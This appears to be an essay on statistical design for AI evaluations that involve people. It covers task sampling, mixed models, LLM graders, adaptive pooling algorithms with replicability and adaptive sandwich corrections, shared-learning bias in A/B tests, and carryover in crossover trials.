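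Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists, and having few tasks can cap it. Judd and colleagues consider an experiment in which each condition has its own tasks, the true effect is half a standard deviation, and tasks account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, with eight tasks the expected t-statistic, which is roughly the difference divided by its standard error, can't exceed 1.3 however many people take part, and a p-value below 0.05 requires about 2.4. With 32 tasks, the limit rises to 2.6 and the threshold falls to about 2.0. They cite a review of one research area whose studies averaged 80 participants and 12 targets, which suggests that researchers often add participants when they should add targets.

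The same reasoning applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) recommends new tasks as well as new people, because reusing the original tasks also reproduces their peculiarities.

### An argument for fewer tasks

Simonsohn thinks researchers in the tradition that began with Coleman and Clark ask the wrong question. He thinks experimenters should choose stimuli to make sure that any effect has the cause they think it has, and that five to ten well-chosen stimuli are often more than enough. He would rather see the result for each stimulus than a more sophisticated average.

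One of Simonsohn's examples is a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. It used 20 pairs of stories, and the average effect was highly significant, but nearly half of the pairs showed no clear effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, on purpose in one version and by accident while chopping vegetables in the other. He suspects that participants wanted to get the man help rather than punish him. A mixed model, the standard tool for averaging over people and stimuli, would have allowed for this unusual result without showing why it was unusual.

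His argument is strongest for experiments that test an explanation. If a researcher wants to know whether an assistant's follow-up questions help people by recovering missing details, ten tasks built around missing details may be better than 100 picked at random. The argument is weaker for the pair performance and access effects that developers and health services need, because those are averages over the tasks people bring. Even then, the results for each task are worth checking, because an average access effect of zero could mean that a chatbot makes no difference, or that it helps people with five illnesses and harms people with five others.

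### Turns in a conversation

A researcher who scores every turn of a conversation can get several thousand rows of data from 200 chats. Those rows are rarely independent, because a misunderstanding in the second turn can spoil the third and fourth, and the person may give up by the fifth.

Treating the conversation as a group with a single intraclass correlation doesn't fully describe how its turns are related, because neighbouring turns are usually more alike than distant ones. Judd and colleagues also assume that, once the model has allowed for people and tasks, no answer affects a later one, but in a conversation answers are meant to influence later ones.

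The simplest solution is to compute one score per conversation, or one per person, and analyse those scores. This also avoids weighting users by how many turns they take. Suppose one user has a two-turn chat and rates both replies as good, while another has an 18-turn chat and rates half of the replies as good. Counting turns, 11 of 20 replies were good, or 55%. Averaging the two users' scores gives 75%. These are different estimands, and neither is wrong. But counting turns lets the system under test change the weights. If its failures make conversations longer, its unhappiest users get the most weight.

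A researcher who analyses individual turns should cluster the standard errors by the unit of randomisation or at a higher level. When a study assigns people to systems, this means grouping all of a person's turns across conversations.

### Partners, debates and graders in common

Participants who never meet can still have correlated outcomes because they share someone, such as a psychotherapist. If ten therapists treat 20 patients each, some patients do better because they share a good therapist. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05 between patients of the same therapist, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 200 patients provide about as much information as 103 independent patients. If five therapists use a new method and the other five use the old one, the comparison depends largely on whether the new method happened to get better therapists. As a general rule, Judd and colleagues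 advise having each sampled unit appear in both conditions where possible. Here, each therapist would treat some patients with each method, provided they can keep the methods apart.

AI studies have several equivalents of the therapist. Twenty judges who read the same debate share its particular arguments, so a study with 500 judges and five debates has only a small sample of debates. Human advisers or debaters who serve several participants create the same dependence. A frozen system is a partner that everyone in a condition shares, which is no problem if the claim is about that system. If the claim is about AI assistants in general, though, the study has a sample of one. (When the system learns from its users during the study, it ties their outcomes together in ways that these formulas don't cover.)

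A rating can depend as much on the match between the rater and the item as on either one alone. Judd and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between raters accounted for 15% of the variance and differences between faces for 26%, but 33% came from particular raters liking particular faces. Ratings of chatbot replies could show a similar pattern where taste is involved.

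The same graders also rate many outputs, so their habits can bias the results. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes severity, a rater's tendency to give low scores, and centrality, the tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. If a severe rater grades more of system A's output than of other systems', A looks worse than it is. The paper uses a many-facet Rasch model, a technique from educational testing, to estimate each rater's behaviour separately from the quality of what they rated. This requires enough overlap in what the raters grade to compare them.

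An AI grader that scores everything has no such overlap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a researcher who compares writing interfaces with 1,000 participants and has a language model grade the essays. If the model slightly favours the longer essays that one interface encourages, adding participants will only make the false difference look more certain. Good agreement with human graders doesn't rule this out. In Arawjo's simulations with numeric scores, the risk of false positives for many agreement measures was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The remedy is prediction-powered inference, in which people grade some of the essays and the researcher uses their grades to estimate the model's bias and correct the comparison. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

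### Mixed models or clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors change only the calculation of an estimate's uncertainty. The estimate itself can still be a simple difference between two averages. For each person, the researcher adds up how far their answers fall above or below what the analysis predicts, then calculates the uncertainty from how much those totals vary across people. The method allows one person's answers to depend on one another in any way, so it is well suited to conversations.

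Cluster-robust standard errors usually understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which clusters its results by the composition of the AI team, addresses this with the CR2 correction and adjusted degrees of freedom. Clustering by person also doesn't account for the uncertainty from sampling tasks. Clustering by both person and task can, but with ten tasks it relies on very little data.

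A mixed model describes the sources of variation explicitly. If each person does tasks under both conditions, and each task appears in both, the model for person p on task q is:

Y = β₀ + β₁c + (aₚ + bₚc) + (g_q + d_qc) + e

Here c marks the condition and β₁ measures its average effect. The random intercepts aₚ and g_q allow some people to be better and some tasks easier. The random slopes bₚ and d_q allow the effect to differ between people and between tasks. The fitted model also estimates the size of each kind of variation, which a researcher needs to plan the next study. It does assume that the random effects follow a normal distribution and that the leftover errors are independent.

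Software makes it easy to treat tasks as nested within participants by mistake, as though each person had a different set, when everyone had the same tasks. Judd and colleagues have seen this error in published analyses. The output looks like that of a proper mixed model, but the model leaves out the variation between tasks.

The methods can also estimate different quantities when the outcome is yes or no. For example, if two equally common kinds of user succeed 20% and 80% of the time without help, an assistant that multiplies everyone's odds of success by 4 raises their success rates to 50% and 94%. The overall rate rises from 50% to 72%, which multiplies the overall odds by only 2.6. A mixed logistic model estimates the 4-fold increase in a given person's odds, while a simple regression with clustered errors estimates the 2.6-fold increase in the overall odds. A health service deciding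 what to offer its patients wants the overall rates. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports both kinds of result, with overall percentages and tests of the effect within each medical case.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used generalised estimating equations, which estimate overall effects while allowing answers to be correlated. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four of 18 customer-service tasks. Dividing the tasks this way kept sessions to 35–40 minutes while covering six levels of difficulty. The analysis adjusted for difficulty, but 18 tasks are still a small sample for conclusions about customer service in general.

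### How many random slopes

Barr and colleagues argue that a study testing a hypothesis fixed in advance should use the "maximal" model, with every random slope the design allows. Leaving out a slope means assuming that the condition affects every person, or every task, equally. They found that models with only random intercepts could have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates when effects varied. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* reports inflated false-positive rates even when the omitted variation is small.

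In the earlier comparison of two systems, with 200 people, 10 tasks and a difference that varied by 10 points between tasks, the correct standard error was 4.2 points. Without the task slopes, the calculated standard error would be about 2.8 points, and a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 19%. More participants would make this worse, because the calculated standard error would keep shrinking towards zero while the true one would not fall below 3.2 points.

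Bates, Kliegl and colleagues took the opposing view in 2015, arguing that researchers should drop terms the data can't support. Maximal models have many variances to estimate, and with a small dataset the software may fail to find a solution. But simulations that Barr and colleagues published in 2013 count against dropping terms too readily. Maximal models lost surprisingly little power even when the slopes were unnecessary, and using the data to choose terms typically gained almost nothing. Judd and colleagues generally agree with Barr and colleagues, but would drop complicated interactions if the model won't fit.

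The disagreement is narrower in practice than it sounds. The slopes for the condition under test keep its p-value from being too small, so they should be the last to be removed. The clinician-input study ran each case 20 times and included a random intercept for case but no slope. Its test therefore assumes that the condition shifts the odds by the same factor in every case, so the result is more reliable for those cases than for new ones. When a dataset has too few tasks to estimate a slope, the researcher should limit the claim to the tasks in the study, because removing the slope doesn't solve the problem.

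### Guidance written for tests without people

Much of the recent guidance on AI evaluation starts with basics because statistical practice in the field has been poor. Arawjo cites a count that found only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Miller recommends using clustered standard errors when questions come in groups, and analysing the difference on each question when two models answer the same questions.

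Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend considering mixed models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They apply Clark's distinction, made more than fifty years earlier, to exam questions by separating benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. NIST's *New Report* explains that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

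These methods sample questions but not people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) both explicitly cover only automated evaluations. When a study has participants, the researcher has to decide whether a claim extends beyond the sampled tasks and, separately, whether it extends beyond the sampled people.

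Miller suggests having a model answer each question several times to average out its randomness. In one of his examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third. This doesn't work with people, because they remember a question they have already seen. The researcher can ask more people instead, but then has no direct way to tell an inconsistent person from one who finds that particular question hard.

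*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* does cover people. Its guideline on sample size recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, but it doesn't mention the number of tasks. A team could follow it and still use only ten tasks with 2,000 participants. In the example above, increasing the number of people from 200 to 2,000 would reduce the standard error only from 6.5 points to 6.3.

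## Systems that learn from one participant and act on the next

Participants can affect one another's results without meeting or sharing a task. Suppose Ana, a participant in one of the Oralytics toothbrushing trials, brushes longer on Monday evening after getting a message. The algorithm's estimate of how well messages work goes up slightly, so on Tuesday it is slightly more likely to send one to Ben. Ben's brushing on Tuesday then depends partly on Ana's on Monday. This is a pooling algorithm, which updates during the study on data from several participants and uses what it learns to decide how to treat each of them. Trial designers use pooling because one person's brushing is too noisy to learn from quickly.

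*Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2022) shows that standard variance estimates can be too small when an algorithm pools data across participants. Those estimates rely on chance differences between people averaging out. Under pooling, chance results in the first week change how the algorithm treats everyone in the second, so their effects may not average out. Clustering the standard errors by person doesn't solve this, because the dependence is between people.

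Bibaut, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential causal inference in a single world of connected units*, treat the data from a whole trial of this kind as a single observation. They can still estimate effects by assuming that everyone, at every time, responds to a given recorded history according to the same probabilities. The effective sample size then depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of time points. But this assumption is strong if people lose interest in ways the records don't capture.

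### One trial design, two results

Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which recruiting more people doesn't help. The trial has two steps and a treatment, such as a message. At step one, each person has a 50% chance of getting the message, which has no effect. At step two, the message lowers the outcome by 0.25, to imitate people losing interest. The average outcome without the message is zero, and every outcome includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

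Between the steps, the algorithm applies an ε-greedy rule, which usually picks the option with the better average so far and occasionally picks at random. With ε = 0.1, each person's chance of a message at step two is 95% if people who got one at step one did better on average, and 5% if they did worse. Since the message did nothing at step one, noise decides which of these happens. The average outcome over the two steps is then one of the following:

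messages ahead by luck: ½ × (0 − 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ −0.119

messages behind by luck: ½ × (0 − 0.05 × 0.25) ≈ −0.006

Each result is equally likely. Adding people makes the difference at step one smaller, but the rule uses only its sign, which is still equally likely to be positive or negative. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 trials with 100,000 people each, the results still didn't settle on a single value.

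With 100,000 people, the usual standard error is about 0.002, so a researcher who ran one of these trials would get a 95% interval of roughly −0.119 ± 0.004 or −0.006 ± 0.004. Both intervals are far from −0.0625, the average over all possible trials, but the researcher would have no warning of this.

The estimate of −0.119 is accurate if the estimand is how people fare under the particular rule learned in this trial, but poor if it is how people would fare if someone started the same algorithm again with new participants.

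The example relies on an exact tie at step one, but small trials can behave similarly without one. If the message raised the outcome by 0.1 standard deviations at step one and 100 people took part, the ε-greedy rule would still favour the wrong option about 31% of the time.

A tie can also come from an oversimplified model. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a treatment helps people at both ends of a scale and harms people in the middle, but the algorithm fits a straight line. The best straight line is flat at zero, so whom the algorithm treats again depends on noise. One estimated treatment coefficient was clearly positive in some simulated trials and clearly negative in others, and its spread across trials barely shrank when the number of people rose from 100,000 to a million.

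### Replicable algorithms

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the algorithm and define a property that rules it out. Imagine running the same trial twice with separate samples from the same population. Let πₜ(x, a) be the probability that the first run's algorithm gives treatment a to a person in situation x at time t, and let π′ₜ(x, a) be the same for the second run. The algorithm is replicable if, at every decision time and for every margin δ above zero:

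P(largest difference between πₜ and π′ₜ > δ) → 0 as the number of people grows

The probability must shrink in this way even for the least favourable population under consideration. The ε-greedy rule does not meet this requirement because, in the two-step example, there is a 50% chance that the probabilities learned in two runs differ by 0.9, however large the runs are.

Standard Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, also fails. In a very large version of the two-step trial, that probability is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the trial's average outcome could be anywhere from −0.125 to 0.

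Boltzmann sampling passes because it replaces the ε-greedy rule's sudden jump with a smooth curve. If d is the estimated advantage of sending a message, one version sets the probability of sending it to:

0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(−sd))

Here s controls how steep the curve is. With s = 5 and 100,000 people, noise would usually move the probability no more than 1.5 percentage points from 50%, and nearly every trial would give a result close to −0.0625. The algorithm remains replicable as long as s doesn't grow without limit as people join. Oralytics and several other health trials use modified forms of Thompson sampling that are also replicable.

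A smoother rule for choosing treatments can lead to worse outcomes for participants. In a simulation with 50 decisions per person, Zhang and colleagues found an average outcome of 0.46 under ε-greedy, 0.21 under Boltzmann sampling and 0.05 when a coin flip decided each treatment. But the standard 95% intervals for ε-greedy contained the true value in only 61% of trials with 100 people and 23% of trials with 1,000. Coverage was lower in the larger trials because their intervals were narrower while the results still varied between runs. For Boltzmann sampling with 1,000 people, the standard intervals contained the true value in 94% of trials.

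The damage depends on the setting, though. In a second simulation, based on data from the Oralytics pilot, average outcomes under the two rules were almost identical, and the standard intervals for ε-greedy contained the true value about 95% of the time. But a trial designer may not know in advance which simulation the real trial will resemble.

### The adaptive sandwich estimator

Even with a replicable algorithm, the usual standard error can be too small in a trial of any realistic size, because the runs still differ somewhat. Zhang, Janson and Murphy correct for this with the adaptive sandwich estimator. (The ordinary "sandwich" is a common variance formula, named for having one term in the middle and another on both sides.)

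The idea is that each participant affects the final estimate in two ways. One is directly, through their own outcomes. The other is through what the algorithm learned from them and then did to everyone. Suppose the algorithm updates only once and summarises what it has learned in a single number, β. Let dᵢ be how far person i's outcome is from the average, and gᵢ the person's contribution to the error in β. Let m′ be the amount by which the average outcome changes when β rises by one unit. For a large number of people, n:

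error in the estimate ≈ (1/n) × sum of (dᵢ + m′gᵢ)

The ordinary variance formula uses only the dᵢ, while the adaptive one uses the whole bracket. Each update adds a term to the bracket.

In the two-step example with Boltzmann sampling and s = 5, the extra term makes the standard error about 8% larger. With s = 50, the standard error is about four times larger. The steeper the curve, the more a little noise at step one changes the treatment at step two. The ε-greedy rule has a jump instead of a slope, so m′ doesn't exist and the correction can't be calculated.

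Zhang, Janson and Murphy tested the method in simulated trials with 50 decisions per person, where the analysis ignored the lingering effect of earlier treatments. With 500 people, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 45.9% of the time in the worst case, compared with 95.25% for the corrected intervals. With a gentler curve and a weaker lingering effect, the ordinary intervals contained it 93.3% of the time. The corrected intervals were less reliable in small trials, containing the true value 90.9% of the time with 50 people in the harshest setting.

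The ordinary and adaptive formulas agree when small changes in the algorithm's rule don't change the quantity being estimated. For instance, if a message always adds ten seconds of brushing for everyone, the effect is ten seconds whatever rule the algorithm uses to send it. But if messages lose their effect with repetition, the average effect depends on how many the algorithm has already sent.

### Why the number of participants changes the question

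In most studies, recruiting more people gives a more precise answer to the same question. With a pooling algorithm, it also changes what people receive, because an algorithm that has learned from 10,000 people makes different choices from one that has learned from 100.

Suppose a message raises the outcome by 0.1 standard deviations at both steps of a two-step trial, and the algorithm uses the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. With 100 people, it favours the right option in about 69% of trials, and its choices at step two improve the average outcome by 0.017 standard deviations compared with choosing by coin flip. With 10,000 people, it almost always favours the right option, and the improvement is 0.045. The algorithm appears more than twice as good in the larger trial, although its code and the effect of the message are the same.

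Zhang and colleagues therefore define their estimand as the outcome the algorithm would produce as the number of people grows without limit. This suits a health app that will learn from a whole population, but a clinic that plans to run its own copy for 200 patients should want an estimate for 200. A small trial and a much larger replication could also give different answers without either being wrong.

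### A/B tests with shared learning

An A/B test randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product. When the versions are recommendation algorithms, they often keep learning during the test from the same pool of data, so the performance of each depends partly on data generated by the other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

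They found signs of it in a test on a large recommender system, where the new version promoted recently published content. The test assigned whole countries to each version, but users in different countries can share tastes. Among the control countries, those whose users had more in common with users in treated countries engaged more with recent content, even though their version didn't promote it. Shared learning would explain this correlation well, but the correlation doesn't prove that it was the cause.

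Shared learning can even make the worse algorithm win a comparison. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) study a "greedy" algorithm that always picks the option with the best average so far, in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 20% of the time, and the algorithm tries each once. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the better option fails and the worse one succeeds. A greedy algorithm running alone would then never try the better option again, because that option's average is zero and the other's never falls to zero.

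In an A/B test against an algorithm that does explore, the greedy algorithm gets the data from the other's experiments and soon switches to the better option. The exploring algorithm's users receive the worse options tried in those experiments, so the greedy algorithm appears better. Li and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total shortfall from always choosing the best option. They proved that the greedy algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with common exploring algorithms. A company that relied on the test would choose the greedy algorithm for everyone and lose the exploration that had made it look good. They also found that when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test still tends to favor the better one.

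Li and colleagues suggest a check that fits how companies already introduce new versions, by gradually increasing the share of users who get them. If the overall average falls as the apparent winner gets more users, the winner may have been relying on the other algorithm's data. The check compares different periods, so a seasonal dip could also trigger it.

The obvious fix is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. Brennan and colleagues simulated this design and two others, one that assigned clusters of similar users together and one that divided the items as well as the users between the algorithms. All three reduced the bias, but separating the data leaves each algorithm with less to learn from, which can hurt one more than the other. Assigning clusters avoids that problem but gives less precise estimates. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*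 (2023) proposes keeping the shared pool and weighting each data point by how likely it was to come from each group. Brennan and colleagues object that those probabilities may be hard for a platform to estimate.

Separating the data also leaves only one learning run per algorithm. If one run goes badly because of early luck, as in the two-step trial, experimenters can't tell whether a second run would have gone differently, even with millions of users.

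### Preference training in rounds

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. A new group may then compare answers from the updated model. The second group's judgements depend on the first group's, because the first group helped determine which answers the second group sees.

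Training a model on one group's choices before collecting the next group's can make an early mistake hard to correct. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with a clarifying question, and people like these answers as much as those without one. By chance, the first group slightly prefers answers without one, and training cuts the share that begin with a question to 5%. If the software draws both answers in a pair at random, the share of pairs with one answer of each kind falls from 50% to 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. A second group making 1,000 comparisons would then compare the two kinds about 95 times, down from 500.

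Chance events in an early round can also affect later rounds through the developer's decisions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that learn from people as going through repeated cycles of learning, analysis and redeployment, with people revising the algorithm between deployments. A different first round might have led the developer to make different revisions, so repeating the whole process would mean repeating the revisions too.

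If two training methods have each produced only one model, a study with thousands of raters can show that people prefer one model to the other, but it can't show that the preferred model's training method is better in general, because the study includes only one training run per method.

### People as steps in a computation

In some designs, one person's output is deliberately the next person's input. One example is Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, which is based on a family of algorithms that explore a probability distribution by taking random steps through it. Suppose a psychologist wants to know what people imagine when they think of a happy face. A participant sees two faces, the current one and a random variation on it, and chooses the one that looks more like a happy face. The chosen face becomes the current one for the next participant.

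The method works if people choose in the right proportions. Let p(x) be how strongly people associate face x with happiness, scaled so that the values for all faces add up to 1. If people pick face y over face x with probability p(y) / (p(x) + p(y)), the chain eventually visits each face in proportion to p. To see why, take two faces with p = 0.6 and p = 0.3, and suppose the software is equally likely to propose either as an alternative to the other. If the chain is already visiting them in those proportions, the flow in each direction is the same:

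0.6 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.2 and 0.3 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.2

In Gibbs sampling with people, each participant uses a slider to adjust one feature, such as the curve of the mouth, while the other features stay fixed. The next participant adjusts another feature.

Suppose 1,000 people respond once each, in 20 chains of 50. Clustering by person would change nothing, because each person gives only one response. But neighbouring faces in a chain are very similar. Suppose a measurement of the faces, such as mouth width, has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, and this correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step. A chain of 50 then gives about as much information about the average as three independent faces, and the 20 chains together give about as much as 65.

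The chain is therefore the unit of replication. The researcher can calculate one average per chain and analyse the 20 averages. A single chain of 1,000 people would contain a similar amount of information, equivalent to about 53 independent faces, but the researcher could not check whether another chain would have ended up somewhere else. With several chains, the researcher can start them from very different faces, discard the early steps and check whether the chains converge. To compare two sets of instructions, the researcher should assign whole chains to each set and let each person take part in only one chain.

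Relayed problem decomposition works similarly, but the aim is to solve a problem. One person works on it for a few minutes, then leaves notes for a stranger, who continues from there. Alignment researchers are interested in these relays because some proposals for overseeing AI involve breaking a question that is too hard for one person into smaller pieces. They can use a relay to test whether the answers to those pieces can be combined to answer the original question.

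If ten teams of ten people attempt a problem and six teams solve it, the sample size is ten, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 26% to 88%. Counting each of the 100 people as a separate success or failure would give an interval of about 50% to 70%, which is much too narrow. Small chances of error can also add up over a relay. If each person has a 95% chance of passing on the work without a fatal mistake, and nobody repairs such mistakes, a ten-person relay succeeds only about 60% of the time.

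### The cost of each remedy

Freezing the system is the simplest remedy because ordinary methods then apply. It suits systems that have finished learning, such as an agent described by Gazi and colleagues that learned a racing game entirely in simulation and then beat champion players without further updates. It doesn't suit Oralytics, where the learning is part of the treatment.

A researcher can also let the system learn from one group, freeze it and test it on another group. In the two-step example, this would accurately show how people fare under a rule that sends messages 95% of the time, but not that another run might have learned to send them 5% of the time.

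To find that out, a researcher needs separate copies of the system, each learning from its own group of people. The copy becomes the unit of randomisation. In the example below, each condition has 1,000 people. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and the true averages of copies within a condition have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Copies per condition | People per copy | Actual standard error (points) | Standard error if the analysis ignores copies (points) |
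| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

With one copy per condition, the actual standard error is more than twice what the usual analysis reports, and researchers can't detect the problem from the data because there is no second copy to compare. Going from one copy to five gives most of the benefit. The table probably overstates the benefit of adding copies, because copies that learn from fewer people will probably differ more from one another. They may also perform worse. The study then estimates the effect of a system that learned from 50 or 200 people, which is a serious drawback if the real product will learn from a million.

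A smoother update rule avoids dividing the participants. If an algorithm is replicable and the trial is large, one run is a reasonable guide to what other runs would do. But participants may get less effective treatment during the trial. In the simulation, average outcomes were 0.21 under the smooth rule and 0.46 under ε-greedy. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can be replicable and still learn as efficiently as possible.

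Correcting the variances requires no extra participants, but the researcher has to plan for it before the trial because the adaptive sandwich estimator needs a smooth update rule and a minimum probability of assigning each treatment. The estimator corrects only the uncertainty, so it would not fix a biased comparison between two algorithms that share data.

*Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Freidling, Zhao and Gao, 2024) offers a different correction for trials that adapt in a few distinct stages. In its example, the first stage of a drug trial determines which patients the second stage recruits. The simplest valid analysis discards the first stage's data. The paper's method keeps that data, but compares the actual result only with results under those random assignments that would have led to the same choice of patients. The method needs no model of the outcomes,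 but each person can take part only once, which excludes trials like Oralytics.

Oralytics combines two of these remedies. Zhang and colleagues describe plans for a trial that randomly assigns people to ordinary dental care, with or without the app. If one pooling algorithm serves everyone with the app, the trial contains a single learning run, and its conclusions about the algorithm depend on the smooth update rule and the corrected variance. Those methods are harder to apply to a large language model that learns from preferences, because the theory assumes a fixed set of parameters that converge as more people take part. A developer who can do only one training run can still test the finished model on new people, but should limit the claim to that model.

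## Participants who learn, tire and adapt during the study

Participants change between the first session and the last, even when the system they use is frozen. Suppose a participant works through twenty questions about income tax with a chatbot. By the end, they know more about tax, have learned to give the chatbot all the figures at once, and are getting tired. They have started checking its sums after catching an arithmetic mistake in the eighth question. They have also come to believe, perhaps wrongly, that they can deduct the cost of a home office.

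Whether a change like this is a nuisance or a result depends on the estimand.

| Change in the participant | A nuisance in a study of | The outcome in a study of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice at the task | how much help improves today's answers | whether a tutor teaches |
| Practice with the system | which system is better for regular users | how long newcomers take to learn a system |
| Fatigue | how accurate reviewers are when fresh | how many errors they miss late in a shift |
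| Changed trust | how useful a system's advice can be | whether people learn when to rely on it |
| Lasting change of belief | how people react to one message | whether a system persuades or misleads |

All five changes can affect the same accuracy figure, so a researcher can't separate them using a graph of accuracy over time, but can learn more by changing one thing at the end of the session. A few tax questions without the chatbot show what the person has learned about tax, and a task on a new subject with the same chatbot shows what they have learned about using it. If scores recover after a night's sleep, fatigue probably caused the earlier fall. A planted mistake shows whether the person still checks the sums, and a question about home offices a month later shows whether the belief has lasted.

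Practice with the system is easy to overlook, because most people already know how to type into a chat window. But Park and colleagues found that participants in lab studies of generative AI fell back on familiar ways of interacting, and they note that other researchers' interviews have revealed novelty effects. A first session measures how newcomers do, and a tenth would be a better guide to how an office's regular users do. (The experience that people bring with them is a difference between participants, not a change during the study.)

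### What a crossover trial reports

In a crossover trial, each person works under both conditions, one after the other. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that a crossover can in theory match the precision of a trial with separate groups using half as many people, and that it usually needs even fewer because two scores from one person vary less than scores from two people. If r is the correlation between a person's two scores, the crossover needs (1 − r)/2 times as many participants as a trial with separate groups. With r = 0.6, 40 people can replace 200.

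The drawback is carryover, the effect that an earlier condition still has on a person in a later one. Suppose people score 50 points without an assistant and the assistant adds 10 points while they have it. Having done the task once adds 4 points the second time, under either condition. Working with the assistant also teaches people something that adds a lasting 6 points. Half the participants get each order:

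| Order | First period | Second period | With assistant minus without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant first | 60 | 50 + 4 + 6 = 60 | 0 |
| Assistant second | 50 | 50 + 4 + 10 = 64 | 14 |

The average difference is 7 points, although the assistant adds 10.

In general, let τ be the true benefit and p the gain from having done the task before. Let λ₁ be the carryover from assisted work into the unassisted period, and λ₀ the carryover from unassisted work into the assisted period. The two orders then give these differences:

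assistant first: τ − p − λ₁

assistant second: τ + p + λ₀

average: τ − (λ₁ − λ₀)/2

The estimate is therefore the true difference minus half the difference in carryover. Ho and Min (2025) show in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that the half appears because the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from the two periods, and carryover contaminates only the second. Here the first period gives 60 − 50 = 10, the second gives 64 − 60 = 4, and their average is 7. *A Comparison of Four Methods for the Analysis of N-of-1 Trials* reports simulations that agree with the formula, in which two of the four methods had an error of 10% when carryover was 20%.

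The more an assistant teaches, the smaller the benefit a crossover trial will show. If the lasting lesson raised later scores by 20 points instead of 6, the trial would show no benefit. If people came to depend on the assistant and afterwards did 6 points worse without it, the trial would show a benefit of 13 points. A school deciding whether to adopt the assistant would probably want to compare someone who had it throughout with someone who never had it. In the original example, they would score 70 and 54 in the second period, a difference of 16 points.

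A crossover may still be the better choice for a small study. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and r is 0.6. With 40 people, the typical error is about 4 points for the crossover, which combines the 3 points of bias with chance error, and about 6 for a trial with separate groups. With 400 people, the typical error is about 3 points for the crossover and 2 for separate groups. The 95% interval from the larger crossover would also run from about 5 to 9 points, which excludes the true value.

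Researchers sometimes test for carryover before pooling the two periods. They add each person's two scores and compare the average totals for the two orders, which here are 120 and 114. But these totals include the differences between people that the crossover was meant to remove. With 40 participants, the standard error of the 6-point gap is about 11 points, and the test has only about an 8% chance of detecting it. Even with 400 participants, the chance is about 39%. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that under mild conditions the carryover test always has less power than the test of the treatment itself, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no carryover.

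### Counterbalancing, breaks and learning that lasts

Counterbalancing means giving half the participants each order. In the example, it removed the 4-point effect of practice at the task, because practice raised the difference in one order and lowered it by the same amount in the other. It would also remove the effect of fatigue that lowers everyone's second-period score equally. It can't remove the 6 points, because only people who had the assistant first carry them into the second period.

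The other standard remedy is washout, a break that lets the first condition's effects fade. According to *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, researchers in drug trials can set the length of the break by how quickly the body clears the drug. When a break is impractical, they may use an "analytic washout", which ignores the measurements from the start of each period. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* warns that this relies on untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts.

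Rest relieves fatigue, but what a participant has learned may last for months. *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit* reports on a powered garment that assists the hips during walking. Participants carried a 20-kilogram load with the suit on and off in five sessions over 20 days. The suit reduced the energy they used by 6.2% in the first session and 10.3% in the fifth. Five months later, with no sessions in between, the reduction was still 10.1%. That break was not long enough to make these participants newcomers again, and a longer one might not have worked either.

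Lasting learning therefore calls for a different design. The simplest is to use separate groups, which gives up the economy of the crossover. Another is to train everyone before the comparison until their scores level off, if the estimand concerns practised users. A researcher who wants to measure the learning can also add the two sequences that a crossover leaves out, in which people get the same condition twice. The second-period scores in the example would then be:

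| | Assistant in second period | No assistant in second period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant in first period | 70 | 60 |
| No assistant in first period | 64 | 54 |

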